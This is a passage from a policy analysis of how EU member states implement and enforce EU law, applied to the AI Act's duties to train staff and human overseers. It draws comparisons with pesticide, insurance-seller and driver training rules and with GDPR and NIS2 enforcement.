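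Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama (2016), in *Notified and Substantive Compliance with the EU Law in an Enlarged Europe*, compared eastern and western member states in four policy areas: the internal market, the environment, justice and home affairs, and social policy. The eastern countries were generally better at transposing directives, and they lagged behind in practice only in social policy. Börzel notes that this kind of research relies on evaluation reports that consultancies often write under contract to the Commission, and that the quality of these reports is open to dispute.

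The exception for social policy is relevant because Falkner and her colleagues derived the "world of dead letters" from social policy directives. The category may therefore describe how eastern countries treat workplace rules rather than EU law in general. A duty to train overseers is also a workplace rule, and an authority can check compliance only by finding out what individual employers have done.

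The evidence suggests that practice departs from the law more because states are unable to apply it than because they are unwilling. In a comparison of 27 countries in the same four areas, political support for a policy did not ensure that it worked in practice. The gaps arose where policymakers could not control how others carried it out. Overseers may therefore remain untrained even where a minister strongly supports AI training.

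Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama (2018), in *When Practice Goes beyond Legislators' Expectations*, found that the people who carry out EU policies often do more than national law requires. Whether they do depends on how much support the policy has in society, and it tends to happen where the formal rules are incomplete or ambiguous. Vague rules are therefore not always harmful, since a hospital with strong professional norms might interpret "necessary competence" more strictly than any regulator would.

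Governments sometimes go further than EU law requires. Eva Thomann calls the tailoring of EU rules to national conditions "customization". In *Customizing Europe* (2015), a study of the rules for veterinary drugs in four member states, she argued that research on compliance had neglected countries that exceed the EU minimum. *Moving beyond (non-)compliance* (Thomann and Zhelyazkova, 2017) compared 27 countries in two policy areas, looking at whether national law had more or fewer rules than the directive and whether those rules were stricter or looser. The differences followed patterns by country and by policy, so they were not simply mistakes.

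This research suggests that variation does not necessarily mean failure. Two countries can train overseers differently and both do it well, if one has many experienced credit officers and the other has to start with basic statistics. But tailoring rules to national conditions creates difficulties for companies that work across borders. The OECD warns that transposed directives can be difficult to comply with, create unnecessary costs and fragment the single market. Tailoring also does not help a borrower in a country that has used it to weaken the rule.

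### Do findings about directives apply to a regulation?

Most of this evidence concerns directives, and much of it concerns their transposition into national law. The AI Act is a regulation, so national parliaments do not need to transpose Article 26(2) and cannot do so late or incorrectly. Findings about hostile coalition partners or slow parliaments are therefore much less relevant here.

The AI Act still leaves governments with work that resembles transposing a directive. They have to appoint authorities and set penalties by a deadline, which often takes a national law. Political parties can quarrel over this work and officials can delay it, just as they do with a directive, and the Commission can easily see whether a government has finished.

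The findings about capacity carry over better to regulations, since an authority needs competent staff whatever legal form a rule takes. Börzel got the same results whether she counted breaches of directives alone or included regulations. However, directives are at the core of the cases she studied, so adding regulations was unlikely to change the results much, and her test provides little evidence about regulations on their own.

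Member states can still customize a rule when they cannot change its wording. National authorities can decide what "necessary competence" means when they write guidance or inspect a bank. These differences may be harder to find than differences between national laws, because researchers have to ask inspectors what they accept or watch them work, rather than compare statutes.

The labour directives closely match the AI training duties in one respect: both ended up binding employers of every size. The comparison fits a small recruitment agency better than a bank. A bank's financial supervisor already examines its lending and can add a few questions about the people who oversee its credit-scoring system, but the agency may never have dealt with a regulator that knows anything about AI.

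### What would these theories predict for AI training?

The literacy duty in Article 4 has no required level, carries no fine set by the EU, and applies to a very large number of organisations, many of them small. Researchers developed their theories by studying other laws, so applying them to Article 4 involves inference, but they support several fairly clear expectations.

Governments will probably complete the formal steps eventually. Appointing an authority costs little compared with building a waste water plant, and failure to do so is easy to detect. Governments also have little reason to resist Article 4, since they can comply without spending anything on training. If the Commission opens proceedings, they are more likely to concern missing authorities or penalties than authorities that never check training.

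Prompt appointments may also be a poor predictor of enforcement. Of the nine member states that had designated both kinds of authority by June 2026, Falkner and her colleagues had placed four (Hungary, Ireland, Italy and Slovenia) in the world of dead letters and only two (Denmark and Finland) in the world of law observance. They had not classified the other three. If their typology holds outside labour law, several of the governments that were quickest to appoint authorities will be among the weakest enforcers.

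If member states differ because some lack the capacity to apply EU law, enforcement of AI literacy requirements would vary widely even among governments that care about training. An inspector can check a factory's emissions against a limit, but AI literacy has no such limit, so the inspector must judge whether a firm's measures suit its staff and systems. That takes more expertise per visit, and there are so many small firms that most will never be visited. The differences would depend more on the quality of a country's administration than on its wealth.

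Small firms, like weak administrations, may lack the capacity to comply. A recruitment agency with six employees might be willing to train them but have no idea what to teach. Punishing it would achieve little. A large company that understands the duty and ignores it is a better target for a fine, where national law provides one.

Article 26(2) should work somewhat better once it applies, because deployers that assign incompetent overseers will risk a fine under the Act itself. But a firm that weighs costs will also consider how likely it is to be caught. If its national authority accepts a course certificate as proof of competence, the firm can avoid the fine by buying the cheapest course.

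Some organisations will do more than the law requires, probably where customers, unions or professional bodies care about the result. Such pressure is likely to be weaker for credit scoring than for medicine, since a refused borrower rarely learns who oversaw the decision and cannot know what training that person had.

For the same reason, few people will be able to complain. The Commission relies heavily on complaints and on governments' own reports to learn how a rule works in practice, and it is unlikely to learn much about overseers from either. A country whose authority never checks training records could therefore have no infringements on record, just like a country where every bank tests its overseers on faulty credit scores.

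## What happened when EU law left professional training to member states?

EU law requires AI overseers to be competent but leaves much of the detail to member states. Farmers who spray pesticides, people who sell insurance, and lorry and bus drivers have worked under similar rules for years. Governments eventually set up training systems in all three trades, as one would expect from the research on compliance. There is far less evidence that the training improved people's work. With pesticides, the best documented of the three, authorities checked certificates fairly well but hardly checked the judgement the training was supposed to improve.

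### Pesticide users

Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/128/EC* (2009) requires member states to give professional pesticide users, distributors and advisers access to "appropriate training" from bodies that national authorities designate, and to run a certification system. An annex lists the subjects, from health hazards to calibrating a sprayer, but the directive sets no number of hours, so national authorities decide how much a farmer has to know.

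The European Parliament and Council also told member states to restrict sales of professional pesticides to people who hold a training certificate, so a shop should turn away a farmer without one. By contrast, a bank that buys a credit-scoring system does not have to show the seller that it has a trained overseer.

Governments had until November 2011 to pass the necessary laws, and in 2012 the European Commission opened proceedings against 17 of them for missing the deadline, according to its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022). The European Court of Auditors' *Sustainable use of plant protection products* (2020) mentions only two, Bulgaria and Luxembourg, perhaps because the others caught up quickly. The auditors also found that the Commission had not checked whether the national laws were complete or correct. France's law, for instance, left out one of the directive's main requirements for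 farmers.

Member states set up the training systems more easily. All except Luxembourg had one by the deadline of November 2013, and by 2016 they reported training almost four million people, according to the European Commission's *On Member State National Action Plans* (2017). Courses typically took two to four days. The EU had roughly 10 million farms, but nobody had accurate data on how many people used pesticides professionally, so the Commission could not say what share of them had been trained.

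Italy, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Malta were late in training and certifying people, and Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania supplied no data. In five countries, the certification system left out people who advise farmers on pests. Three of these were Denmark, Finland and Sweden, which Falkner and her colleagues had put in their "world of law observance".

Each government had to adopt a national action plan, but these plans were a poor guide to what happened on farms. Denmark's plan contained no objectives for training. Yet when the European Commission visited six countries in 2017, official farm checks found more than 95% compliance with the certificate requirement in five of them: Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden.

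### What the inspectors did not check

A certificate shows that a farmer has taken a course or otherwise satisfied the authorities that he knows the subjects, but the directive was meant to achieve more than that. Since 2014, professional users have had to practise integrated pest management, which means trying prevention and non-chemical methods first and spraying only if these are not enough. A farmer who finds aphids in his wheat has to judge whether there are enough to justify spraying. This judgement is the part of his work that most resembles a loan officer's decision about a doubtful credit score.

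In 2019 the European Court of Auditors interviewed 33 farmers, of whom 27 said they knew the principles of integrated pest management and applied them. The three member states the auditors visited could not confirm how many farmers actually applied them. Lithuanian inspectors filled in a questionnaire about each farmer's knowledge and practice but did not assess compliance. French inspectors looked at some of the methods farmers used, but the law set no penalties for failings. Dutch inspectors checked that farmers had written down their reasoning but did not compare it with other documents. They found 20% of the users they checked in breach in 2017, and the authorities fined none of them.

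The inspectors had little to check against. The directive lists eight general principles of pest management and leaves member states to turn them into criteria for particular crops and regions. Member states had not done so, according to the European Commission's *On the experience gained by Member States* (2020). This is partly because such criteria are hard to write. The auditors noted that the right decision depends on the crop, soil, farm size, weather and pest, so assessing it takes expertise. National plans focused instead on training, advice and raising awareness.

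The European Commission's *Progress in the implementation of Directive 2009/128/EC* (2020) includes a compliance index that measures how fully member states had put each part of the directive into effect.

| Requirement | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on sales | 92% | 94% |
| Promoting integrated pest management | 69% | 75% |
| Training | 59% | 68% |
| Enforcing integrated pest management | 33% | 34% |

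The figure for training is puzzling, because in 2017 the Commission described compliance with the training and certification rules as high. It may have described compliance more leniently than it scored it. The order of the other rows is easier to explain. An official can easily check whether a shop asks for certificates, and a government can promote good practice by publishing a leaflet, but enforcing good practice means judging individual decisions on individual farms.

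Authorities will face much the same difficulty with "necessary competence" in Article 26(2) of the AI Act, and the experience with pesticides makes it more likely that they will settle for checking training records.

Ireland and Switzerland showed that better checks were possible. Ireland made farmers record why they had sprayed, including the pest they had found and the threshold they had applied. Switzerland, outside the EU, made farm payments depend on similar principles, and its inspectors verified some of them, such as whether a farmer could justify his choice of product. The Commission also ran 14 courses on integrated pest management for member states between 2018 and 2020 to help inspectors. It calculated the 2019 figures before the courses had finished, so the lack of progress in the last row does not fully measure their effect.

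The auditors also found that an undefined term led member states to treat the same products differently. Under EU law, a pesticide cannot be classed as low-risk if users need "specific" protective measures. Dutch authorities refused low-risk status to two products because users had to wear gloves. France and Lithuania granted it to the same two products because they regarded gloves as a normal precaution. Both readings were defensible, since EU law does not define "specific".

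### Did the training make farmers safer?

Studies of pesticide training fairly consistently find that it improves knowledge, but the evidence that it changes behaviour is weaker. *Pesticide safety training to promote sustainable practices* (Grimbuhler and Viel, 2025) describes two reviews, one covering 31 studies and the other 38, and none of the studies took place in Europe. The review of 31 studies, by Afshari and colleagues, found that education improved knowledge and attitudes but did less to change behaviour or reduce exposure to toxic products. The other, a meta-analysis by Ayaz and colleagues, found a moderate effect on behaviour, with the best results in studies that used repeated sessions.

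Grimbuhler and Viel studied the French course that farmers need for their certificate. It lasts two days, and after five years they must return for a one-day refresher. The researchers gave 182 fruit growers and 164 vegetable growers a questionnaire about how they perceived safety on their farm, at the start and end of the course. On a scale from 20 to 100, average scores rose about seven points from around 84. The smallest gains were on rules and best practices.

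This result is weak evidence of what farmers do afterwards. They filled in the second questionnaire in the training room, just after an instructor had told them how important safety was. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers did not observe anybody spraying. People on refresher courses gained less, which the researchers attribute to their having less left to learn.

Damalas and Koutroubas (2017), in *Farmers' Training on Pesticide Use Is Associated with Elevated Safety Behavior*, asked 82 farmers in a cotton-growing part of northern Greece about their conduct. Some had attended seminars run by research institutes or agrochemical companies. These trained farmers reported safer habits, such as wearing protective equipment. However, they were also better educated and younger, at 31 on average compared with 43 for the untrained farmers, so the training may not have been the cause.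 The two groups did not differ significantly in whether pesticides had ever made them ill, but this is weak evidence against training, since some farmers may have fallen ill before they took the course.

Damalas and Koutroubas complained that much education for rural workers is "barely useful" and that some of it takes place mainly to comply with EU law. They wanted practical exercises as well as theory. Their view fits the evidence that overseers learn more from a system's actual errors than from a lecture.

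The European Commission could not quantify how much the directive had reduced the risks of pesticides across the EU. Pesticide users thought it had helped, and national authorities broadly agreed, but most environmental and consumer groups disagreed. An official risk indicator was 20% lower in 2017 than in the baseline period of 2011–2013, but it is based on which products companies sold, so it mostly reflects a shift to less hazardous substances. The number of poisonings would be the most direct measure, but the Commission doubted the accuracy of those figures. It concluded that member states applied the training rules inconsistently and that this limited the directive's effect.

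In June 2022 the Commission proposed replacing the 2009 directive with a regulation. Parliament rejected the proposal in November 2023, and the European Commission (2024) withdrew it the following March. The directive therefore remains in force, along with its national courses and certificates.

### Insurance sellers

The insurance rules were at first about as vague as the AI Act is now. A 2002 directive required intermediaries, such as brokers and agents, to have "appropriate knowledge and ability", and left each member state to decide what this meant. EIOPA, the EU authority that coordinates national insurance supervisors, tried to make this phrase more specific in its *Report on Good Supervisory Practices regarding knowledge and ability requirements* (2013). The 149-page report also covered how sellers should keep their knowledge up to date.

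Legislators then set a minimum. Article 10 of Directive (EU) 2016/97, the Insurance Distribution Directive, requires at least 15 hours of professional training or development a year, and an annex lists the subjects that sellers must know. The requirement covers relevant employees of insurers as well as independent intermediaries. Member states still control the details. They must assess people's knowledge and competence, and they may require a certificate or more hours of training. Germany kept to 15 hours, while Italy requires 30 from most intermediaries.

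The number of registered insurance intermediaries fell between 2016 and 2020. EIOPA's *Report on the application of the Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD)* (2022) lists stricter national professional requirements among the possible reasons, which also include mergers, an ageing workforce and authorities deleting inactive entries. It is therefore impossible to say how many sellers the training rules drove out, or whether those who left were the least competent.

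The same report found that the number of individuals on the registers fell sharply while the number of companies rose. This makes the registers less useful for checking competence, because a customer can look up the firm that sold her a policy but may not find the employee who advised her.

By the second report, continuing training had improved professionalism and competence in some member states, according to Mondaq's *EIOPA publishes second report on the application of the Insurance Distribution Directive*. Some national authorities also found gaps in the training, including on sustainability. The EU had recently introduced rules on sustainable investment, and EIOPA (2024) noted that sellers had trouble finding suitable courses on them. Requiring training does not ensure that good teaching is available, particularly on a new subject. Banks may have similar trouble finding courses on overseeing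 credit-scoring models.

EIOPA also found problems that training would not solve. National authorities had uncovered payments that gave sellers a conflict of interest, and several responded by capping commissions or requiring more disclosure. A seller may know which policy suits a customer and still recommend the one that pays her more. A loan officer with sales targets has a similar reason to approve or refuse applications without looking closely.

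EIOPA's latest report, the *Third IDD application report* (2026), covers 2024 and 2025. It draws on two surveys of national authorities and on feedback from a public event and from industry and consumer representatives. According to Paperjam's *Buying insurance is still too complex for consumers, Eiopa warns*, the report found that the rules had raised standards in some parts of the market, but that customers still found insurance hard to buy and the directive left gaps on digital sales and advice from AI. Supervisors are well placed to notice bad selling, but they are also judging a system that they run. Testing whether 15 hours of training a year leads to better advice would require comparing sellers with different amounts of training, perhaps by sending researchers to pose as customers.

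In 2023 the Commission proposed stricter rules as part of a wider package on retail investment. Advisers on investments sold as insurance would have needed a certificate to prove that they had done their annual training. The requirement would have stayed at 15 hours.

### Professional drivers

EU training rules for lorry and bus drivers are more detailed than those for farmers or insurance sellers. Directive 2003/59/EC, now consolidated as Directive (EU) 2022/2561, requires most of these drivers to obtain an initial qualification on top of their driving licence, and then to take 35 hours of training every five years. That averages seven hours a year, less than half what an insurance seller must do. An annex lists the subjects, which include fuel-efficient driving, loading, rest periods and emergencies.

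National authorities approve and monitor the training centres. When a driver completes the hours, the authority adds a code to his licence or gives him a separate card. Police anywhere in the EU can check the code or card at the roadside in a few seconds, and other member states must accept it.

Drivers can obtain the common code by very different routes. For the initial qualification, a member state can require a course of 280 hours, or 140 in an accelerated version, followed by a test. It can instead require only tests, in which case the directive sets no teaching hours. The difference is large but probably harmless, because drivers on either route must pass a test.

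EU law does not require a test at the end of the 35 hours of later training, so a driver can meet the EU requirement by attending without learning anything, unless their country requires more.

The Commission's 2017 reform proposal relied on an evaluation that had found no major problems in how member states applied the directive. The rules had also made it easier for drivers to work abroad. But some drivers could not get training recognised if they had taken part of it in another country, and course content was only partly relevant to drivers' work. The reform became Directive (EU) 2018/645, which requires training to cover a variety of subjects, including at least one on road safety, and requires member states to exchange information about the certificates they issue or withdraw.

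It is hard to tell whether the training has prevented accidents. Almost every professional driver in the EU has to take it, so researchers have no obvious untrained group for comparison. Accident figures also depend on vehicles, roads and working hours, all of which changed over the same period. Researchers could compare drivers shortly before and after a course, or countries that introduced the training at different times, but even a real effect from seven hours of training a year would be difficult to detect because serious crashes are so rare.

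### How do the AI duties compare?

The three sets of rules have a good deal in common that the AI Act lacks.

| Feature | Pesticide users | Insurance sellers | Drivers | AI Act, Article 4 | AI Act, Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated minimum | List of subjects | 15 hours a year and list of subjects | 35 hours every five years and list of subjects | None | "Necessary" competence, undefined |
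| Certificate | Yes | If the member state requires it | Yes | No | No |
| Register | No EU requirement for users | Yes, for intermediaries | Authorities exchange certificate data | No | No register of overseers |
| Inspection | Checks on farms | National insurance supervisors | Roadside checks and approval of training centres | National authorities, no set frequency | National authorities, no set frequency |
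| Recognition abroad | Not automatic | Yes, through registration at home | Yes | Nothing to recognise | Nothing to recognise |

A minimum number of training hours gives authorities something to check and firms something to plan for. Germany complained that Article 4 caused "too many uncertainties", but it would be unlikely to say that about a rule requiring 15 hours a year. However, counting hours shows only that overseers attended training, not whether they catch faulty scores. The lists of subjects are probably more valuable, since they at least exclude courses on unrelated subjects.

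Certificates work best where someone routinely has a reason to ask for them. Pesticide dealers and traffic police check certificates as part of their work, at little cost to the authority responsible for training. Nobody has a similar reason to check the competence of an AI overseer. The applicants she refuses do not meet her, and the software company has no duty to ask who will oversee its product. Outsiders can find out whether she is competent only if the market surveillance authority investigates.

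Because there was no register of pesticide users, the European Commission could not calculate what percentage of them the four million trained people represented. It had the same problem with sprayers, which need regular inspection. In a survey for the Commission's 2022 evaluation, only eight national authorities could say how many sprayers their country had. The AI Act will require public authorities to register their use of many high-risk systems in an EU database, which will help to count systems, but it does not require anyone to count the people who oversee them.

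The AI Act relies on the inspection arrangements that already exist in each sector. Farm subsidies helped enforce the pesticide rules, because member states must visit at least 1% of subsidised farmers a year to check a range of conditions and can reduce their payments. Supervisors already visit banks, but not most recruitment agencies. The Commission audited training for pesticide users in 19 countries between 2012 and 2014, though EU bodies inspect seafarer training and aviation authorities more systematically. Article 26(2) of the AI Act does not provide for a comparable audit.

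Article 26(2) is stronger than the older rules in one respect, because deployers that break it can face a large fine under the AI Act itself. The Dutch example suggests this may not matter much. Of the three countries the auditors visited, only the Netherlands had set penalties for breaches of the pest management rules, and its authorities did not use them.

Recognition of training in other member states matters least for people who oversee AI systems, because the training they need depends on the system. A driver needs much the same skills in Porto and Gdańsk, so it makes sense for Poland to recognise a certificate earned in Portugal. A loan officer who moves to a bank with a different scoring model needs new training, even if both banks are in the same city.

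### Where the comparison fails

Farmers, insurance sellers and drivers belong to recognised trades, so workers and employers know who is in them. A loan officer, however, may become an overseer when her bank installs new software, without a new contract or job title. Governments could write to farmers through subsidy offices or to brokers through a register, but they have no way of reaching overseers as a group, and some organisations may not realise they have any.

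The older trades also have fairly stable tasks. A five-year certificate is reasonable for someone who sprays apple trees, since new products come with labels and the basic hazards stay the same. A provider can change a scoring model several times in five years, and each change may alter which applicants the model gets wrong. A two-day course could cover the general part of an overseer's work, but what she learned about the model's errors might be out of date within months.

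Overseers also suffer less from their own incompetence than farmers or drivers do. A farmer who mixes chemicals carelessly may poison himself, and a driver who falls asleep may die, so both have some reason to listen to the instructor even if the course is dull. When an overseer misses an error, the harm falls mostly on a stranger. For all these reasons, training will probably be harder to organise for overseers than it was for farmers, where results were already mixed.

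The comparison is too pessimistic in other ways. There are probably far fewer organisations with high-risk AI systems than there are farms. Article 26(2) also puts the duty on the employer, who controls the overseer's training, workload and authority to intervene, whereas the pesticide certificate concerns only what the farmer knows. The overseer's decisions are also easier to reconstruct than the farmer's. An inspector who visits a farm in October cannot see how many aphids there were in May, but deployers of high-risk AI systems must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, so an authority with the right expertise could compare what the system recommended with what the overseer did.

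## What happened when EU law relied on national regulators with scarce expertise?

Like the AI Act, some earlier EU digital laws depended on national regulators with scarce technical expertise. Governments were often late to pass the required national laws or appoint the authorities. The authorities lacked specialists and disagreed about what the EU laws required. Most delays ended within a few years. The shortages of specialists eased but did not disappear, and the disagreements tended to last until legislators changed the law.

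### How the GDPR divides the work

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how organisations use personal data since May 2018. Each member state has at least one independent data protection authority. Article 52(4) requires governments to give these authorities the staff, money, technology and premises they need, much as Article 70(3) of the AI Act does for AI supervisors.

When a company's use of data affects people in several countries, the authority where the company has its main base leads the case, an arrangement called the one-stop shop. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which every national authority has a seat, makes a binding decision. A Portuguese user's complaint about a social network based in Dublin therefore depends heavily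 on how many good investigators the Irish authority employs.

By the time of the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), authorities had registered almost 2,400 case entries in their shared system. Lead authorities had issued about 1,500 draft decisions, 990 of which had led to final decisions finding a breach of the law. The Board had settled only nine disputes, and in all nine it told the lead authority to change its draft. That number may understate how often authorities disagreed, because each dispute takes a lot of staff time and delays the outcome, which gives authorities a reason to compromise.

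Authorities mostly help each other informally. They made around 12,300 informal requests for assistance, which have no deadline and no strict duty to answer, and fewer than 1,000 formal ones. They carried out only five joint operations, and attributed the low number to differences in national procedure and uncertainty about how such operations should work.

Those differences in procedure also slowed ordinary cross-border cases. In July 2023 the Commission proposed a regulation with common rules on complaints, the rights of companies under investigation and cooperation between authorities. The legislators adopted it in November 2025. It normally gives a lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. The new rules apply from April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR took effect.

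### Did data protection authorities get the staff they needed?

Governments did increase regulators' resources. Between 2020 and 2024, staff numbers rose by more than a quarter in 14 member states, and budgets rose by more than half in 13. The figures below, from the same Commission report, show the EU countries at either end of the range.

| Measure | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in staff, 2020–2024 | Ireland 79%, Estonia and Sweden 57%, Bulgaria 56% | Czech Republic −1%, Cyprus 4%, Hungary 8% |
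| Growth in budget, 2020–2024 | Cyprus 130%, Austria 107%, Bulgaria 100%, Estonia 97% | Greece −15%, Slovakia 6%, Czech Republic 8% |
| Decisions imposing corrective measures, 2022 | Germany 3,261, Spain 774, Estonia 332, Lithuania 308 | Czech Republic 8, Netherlands 17, Luxembourg 22 |
| Total fines up to the 2024 report | Ireland €2.8 billion, Luxembourg €746 million, Italy €197 million, France €131 million | Estonia €201,000, Lithuania €435,000 |

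An authority that started with very few people can grow by half and still be small. Extra funding also does not quickly turn into extra staff. The budget of Cyprus's authority more than doubled while its workforce grew by 4%. Authorities told the Commission that low pay, heavy workloads and a lack of freedom to choose their own staff made it hard to recruit and keep people. They also struggled to compete with private employers for specialists in new technologies, many of whom AI supervisors will also be trying to recruit.

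The enforcement figures are even harder to compare. Ireland accounts for two-thirds of all fines by value, largely because big technology companies have their European headquarters there. Estonia has the lowest total fines in the EU, but its legal system does not provide for administrative fines of the usual GDPR kind, so this is weak evidence of a passive regulator. In 2022 it took almost 20 times as many corrective decisions as the much larger Netherlands. Authorities may also count their decisions differently, or settle complaints without a formal decision.

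Across Europe, however, enforcement has increased. By 2024 authorities had opened more than 20,000 investigations on their own initiative and imposed over 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion. The median time to handle a complaint was three months or less in five countries, including Denmark, Spain and Ireland, but up to a year elsewhere.

Authorities still said they had too few people, and named insufficient resources and gaps in technical and legal expertise as the main limits on enforcement. This was partly because their workload also grew. They receive more than 100,000 complaints a year and must handle every one, because a complainant can take them to court. Several told the Commission that they considered most complaints trivial or unfounded, and that handling them left too little time for their own investigations.

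The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *GDPR in practice* (2024) describes the shortages in more detail. In 2022 and 2023, the agency's researchers interviewed 70 people from the data protection authorities of all 27 member states, including heads of authorities and officials who handle complaints and investigations. Most of the problems they described stemmed directly or indirectly from inadequate resources. They also reported lacking investigative tools and research capacity.

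The researchers found that newer authorities and those in smaller countries generally had less money, staff and technology than others, and that their employees often compared themselves with better-equipped colleagues abroad. This is discouraging for AI supervision, because even long-established authorities are new to it.

People who work for a public authority have an interest in saying that it needs a bigger budget, and the Agency did not check their statements. But the Agency had also studied these authorities in 2010 and 2014, and it concluded that the gaps in money and staff had not narrowed enough in the 10 to 15 years since. Article 52(4) had obliged governments to close those gaps for the last part of that period. A similar sentence in the AI Act is unlikely to achieve much more unless somebody enforces it.

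Data protection authorities also have other work, such as supervising how police forces use personal data. Many told the Commission they were worried about extra responsibilities under new digital laws. Some governments have given them a role in supervising AI, or plan to, which makes good use of their experience but draws on the same experts.

### Why do authorities still disagree about the GDPR?

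One of the GDPR's main aims was to end the fragmented approach that had developed under the 1995 data protection directive. The European Commission acknowledged in 2024 that authorities still interpreted key concepts differently. Businesses and other interested groups called this the main obstacle to applying the law consistently.

In clinical trials, for example, researchers need one of the legal grounds listed in the GDPR to use patients' data, such as consent or a task in the public interest. Authorities in three member states each took a different view of which ground was right. A hospital group running one trial in all three could therefore need different documents for the same patients' data under the same regulation.

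More staff would not settle a question like this, because all three authorities may have had good lawyers who reached different conclusions. The Board's job is to reconcile such views, and by November 2023 it had adopted 35 sets of guidelines. Readers found them useful, but also slow to arrive, too long and too theoretical. National authorities sometimes did not follow them or published conflicting guidelines of their own. In countries with several authorities, those authorities sometimes disagreed with each other.

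### How did countries decide which operators were essential?

The EU's first directive on network and information security (NIS), adopted in 2016, gave governments more freedom than the GDPR did. It required operators of essential services, such as power grids, hospitals and banks, to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. Each government had to identify these operators. An operator qualified if it provided a service that was essential to society or the economy and depended on computer networks, and if an incident would significantly disrupt that service.

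The directive set no numerical thresholds for these tests, and governments interpreted them very differently. The number of operators they identified ranged from 20 in Cyprus to 10,897 in Finland, according to the European Commission's *assessing the consistency of the approaches taken by Member States* (2019).

| Country | Essential services listed | Operators identified |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 20 | 10,897 |
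| Portugal | 26 | 1,250 |
| Germany | 15 | 573 |
| Poland | 87 | 142 |
| France | 70 | 127 |
| Netherlands | 12 | 42 |
| Cyprus | 29 | 20 |

Finland's method identified a very large number of health care organisations, and the country alone accounts for more than two-thirds of all operators identified in Europe. States that had identified any operators averaged 633 each with Finland included and about 205 without it. Population does not explain the rest of the variation. Portugal identified almost ten times as many operators as France, and in banking the numbers ranged from 0.07 to 51 per million inhabitants, excluding countries that had identified no banks.

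Governments set very different thresholds for which companies counted as essential. For companies that run the directories computers use to find websites, Germany's threshold was 250,000 managed domain names, Sweden's was 25,000, Malta's was 7,800 and Slovakia's was just over 1,000. A company with 30,000 domains would have had legal duties in Sweden but not in Germany. Other governments used market share, scoring formulas or no official threshold.

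Governments also disagreed about what counted as a service. Estonia listed "electricity supply" as a single item, which could cover almost any electricity company. Bulgaria split electricity into six services, including the operation of electricity markets, which the directive did not cover. Eleven countries went beyond the directive's sectors in this way, including one that added catering.

Delay was a smaller problem. Governments had until May 2018 to pass their national laws, and by September 2019 all 28, including the United Kingdom (then a member), had told the Commission they had fully done so. Only 15 supplied substantial data on their operators by the November 2018 deadline, but 23 had sent everything when the Commission published its report in October 2019.

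The Commission could act against late data. In July 2019 it sent six governments formal notices, the first step in an infringement procedure. It could do much less about differences in method. A country did not necessarily break the law by leaving out a service that its neighbour included, because the directive deliberately left room for national judgement. Governments also did not have to name their operators, so the Commission could not check whether similar companies were on one country's list and missing from another's.

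Governments were supposed to consult each other about operators that worked across borders, but only two did so comprehensively. Countries that finished early had nobody to consult, and some governments treated the operators' names as classified. Some thought they only had to inform each other, while others wanted to use the consultations to align their thresholds.

The report also compared countries that gave the job to one central authority with those that divided it among sector regulators. Sector regulators usually understood their industry better, but companies were apparently more reluctant to give them relevant information because they feared the regulator would use it for other purposes. A bank might similarly hesitate to tell its financial supervisor how many faulty credit scores its staff had missed, even though that supervisor is best able to understand the figure.

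Even so, the Commission said the directive had brought real change to institutions in many countries and prompted a thorough assessment of risks in almost all of them. It also began visiting member states in June 2019 to hear how the directive worked in practice, according to a 2020 file from the Council of the EU.

National methods had still not converged when legislators adopted the second directive, NIS2, in 2022. It replaced national identification with a general rule that covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors. The Netherlands had identified 42 essential operators under the first directive, whereas its new law covers between 8,000 and 10,000 organisations, according to Monterie (2026), in *Helft organisaties mist deadline registratie Cyberbeveiligingswet (NIS2)*. A common rule on size is crude, but different countries can apply it and get comparable results.

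### How late was the second directive?

Governments had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and most missed the deadline. The European Commission's *Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive* (2024) lists Germany, Denmark, Finland and Sweden among the late countries, so countries with strong administrations were late too. Later in 2025, eleven of the 19 governments that had received a reasoned opinion had caught up, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors*.

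| Date | Step | Countries still late |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2024 | Letters of formal notice | 23 |
| 7 May 2025 | Reasoned opinions | 19 |
| Later in 2025 | Euronews count | 8 |
| July 2026 | Referral to the Court of Justice | 4 |

The last four countries were Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands. The European Commission (2026) asked the Court to impose a lump sum on each of them, plus a daily penalty until that country's law was complete.

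The Dutch law took effect on 15 August 2026, almost 22 months after the deadline (Gemeente.nu, *Cyberbeveiligingswet van kracht*, 2026). Ireland still had no law later that month, and the professional services firm Aon warned that the country could face a €2.8 million penalty plus daily fines (The Irish Times, *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines*, 2026). In France, the National Assembly approved a bill at first reading on 17 November 2026 by 464 votes to 64, but deputies and senators still had to agree on a common text (LCP, *Cybersécurité*, 2026).

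These last delays seem more likely to have happened because governments and parliaments gave priority to other business than because expertise was lacking. All four countries have large or well-funded administrations, and the French bill waited more than a year for its vote in the Assembly, then passed by a wide margin.

NIS2 is also changing before every country has applied it. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to clarify parts of the directive, according to Cork Safety Alerts' *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law*. A late government can argue for waiting until the text is final, as some may have done with the AI Act while its 2026 amendment was being negotiated.

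Much work also remains after a country passes the law. Two days before the Dutch law took effect, 2,942 organisations had registered, about a third of those it covers. Some of the others may not have known that the law applied to them. In France, the national cybersecurity agency will have to supervise all organisations with stricter cybersecurity duties, whose number is expected to rise from 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000. Even a generous budget increase is unlikely to give the agency 30 times as many inspectors, so it may be short of staff once the delay ends.

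### Did regulations avoid these delays?

The EU's more recent digital laws are mostly regulations. Governments do not have to transpose them, but they have often been late to appoint the authorities that enforce these laws.

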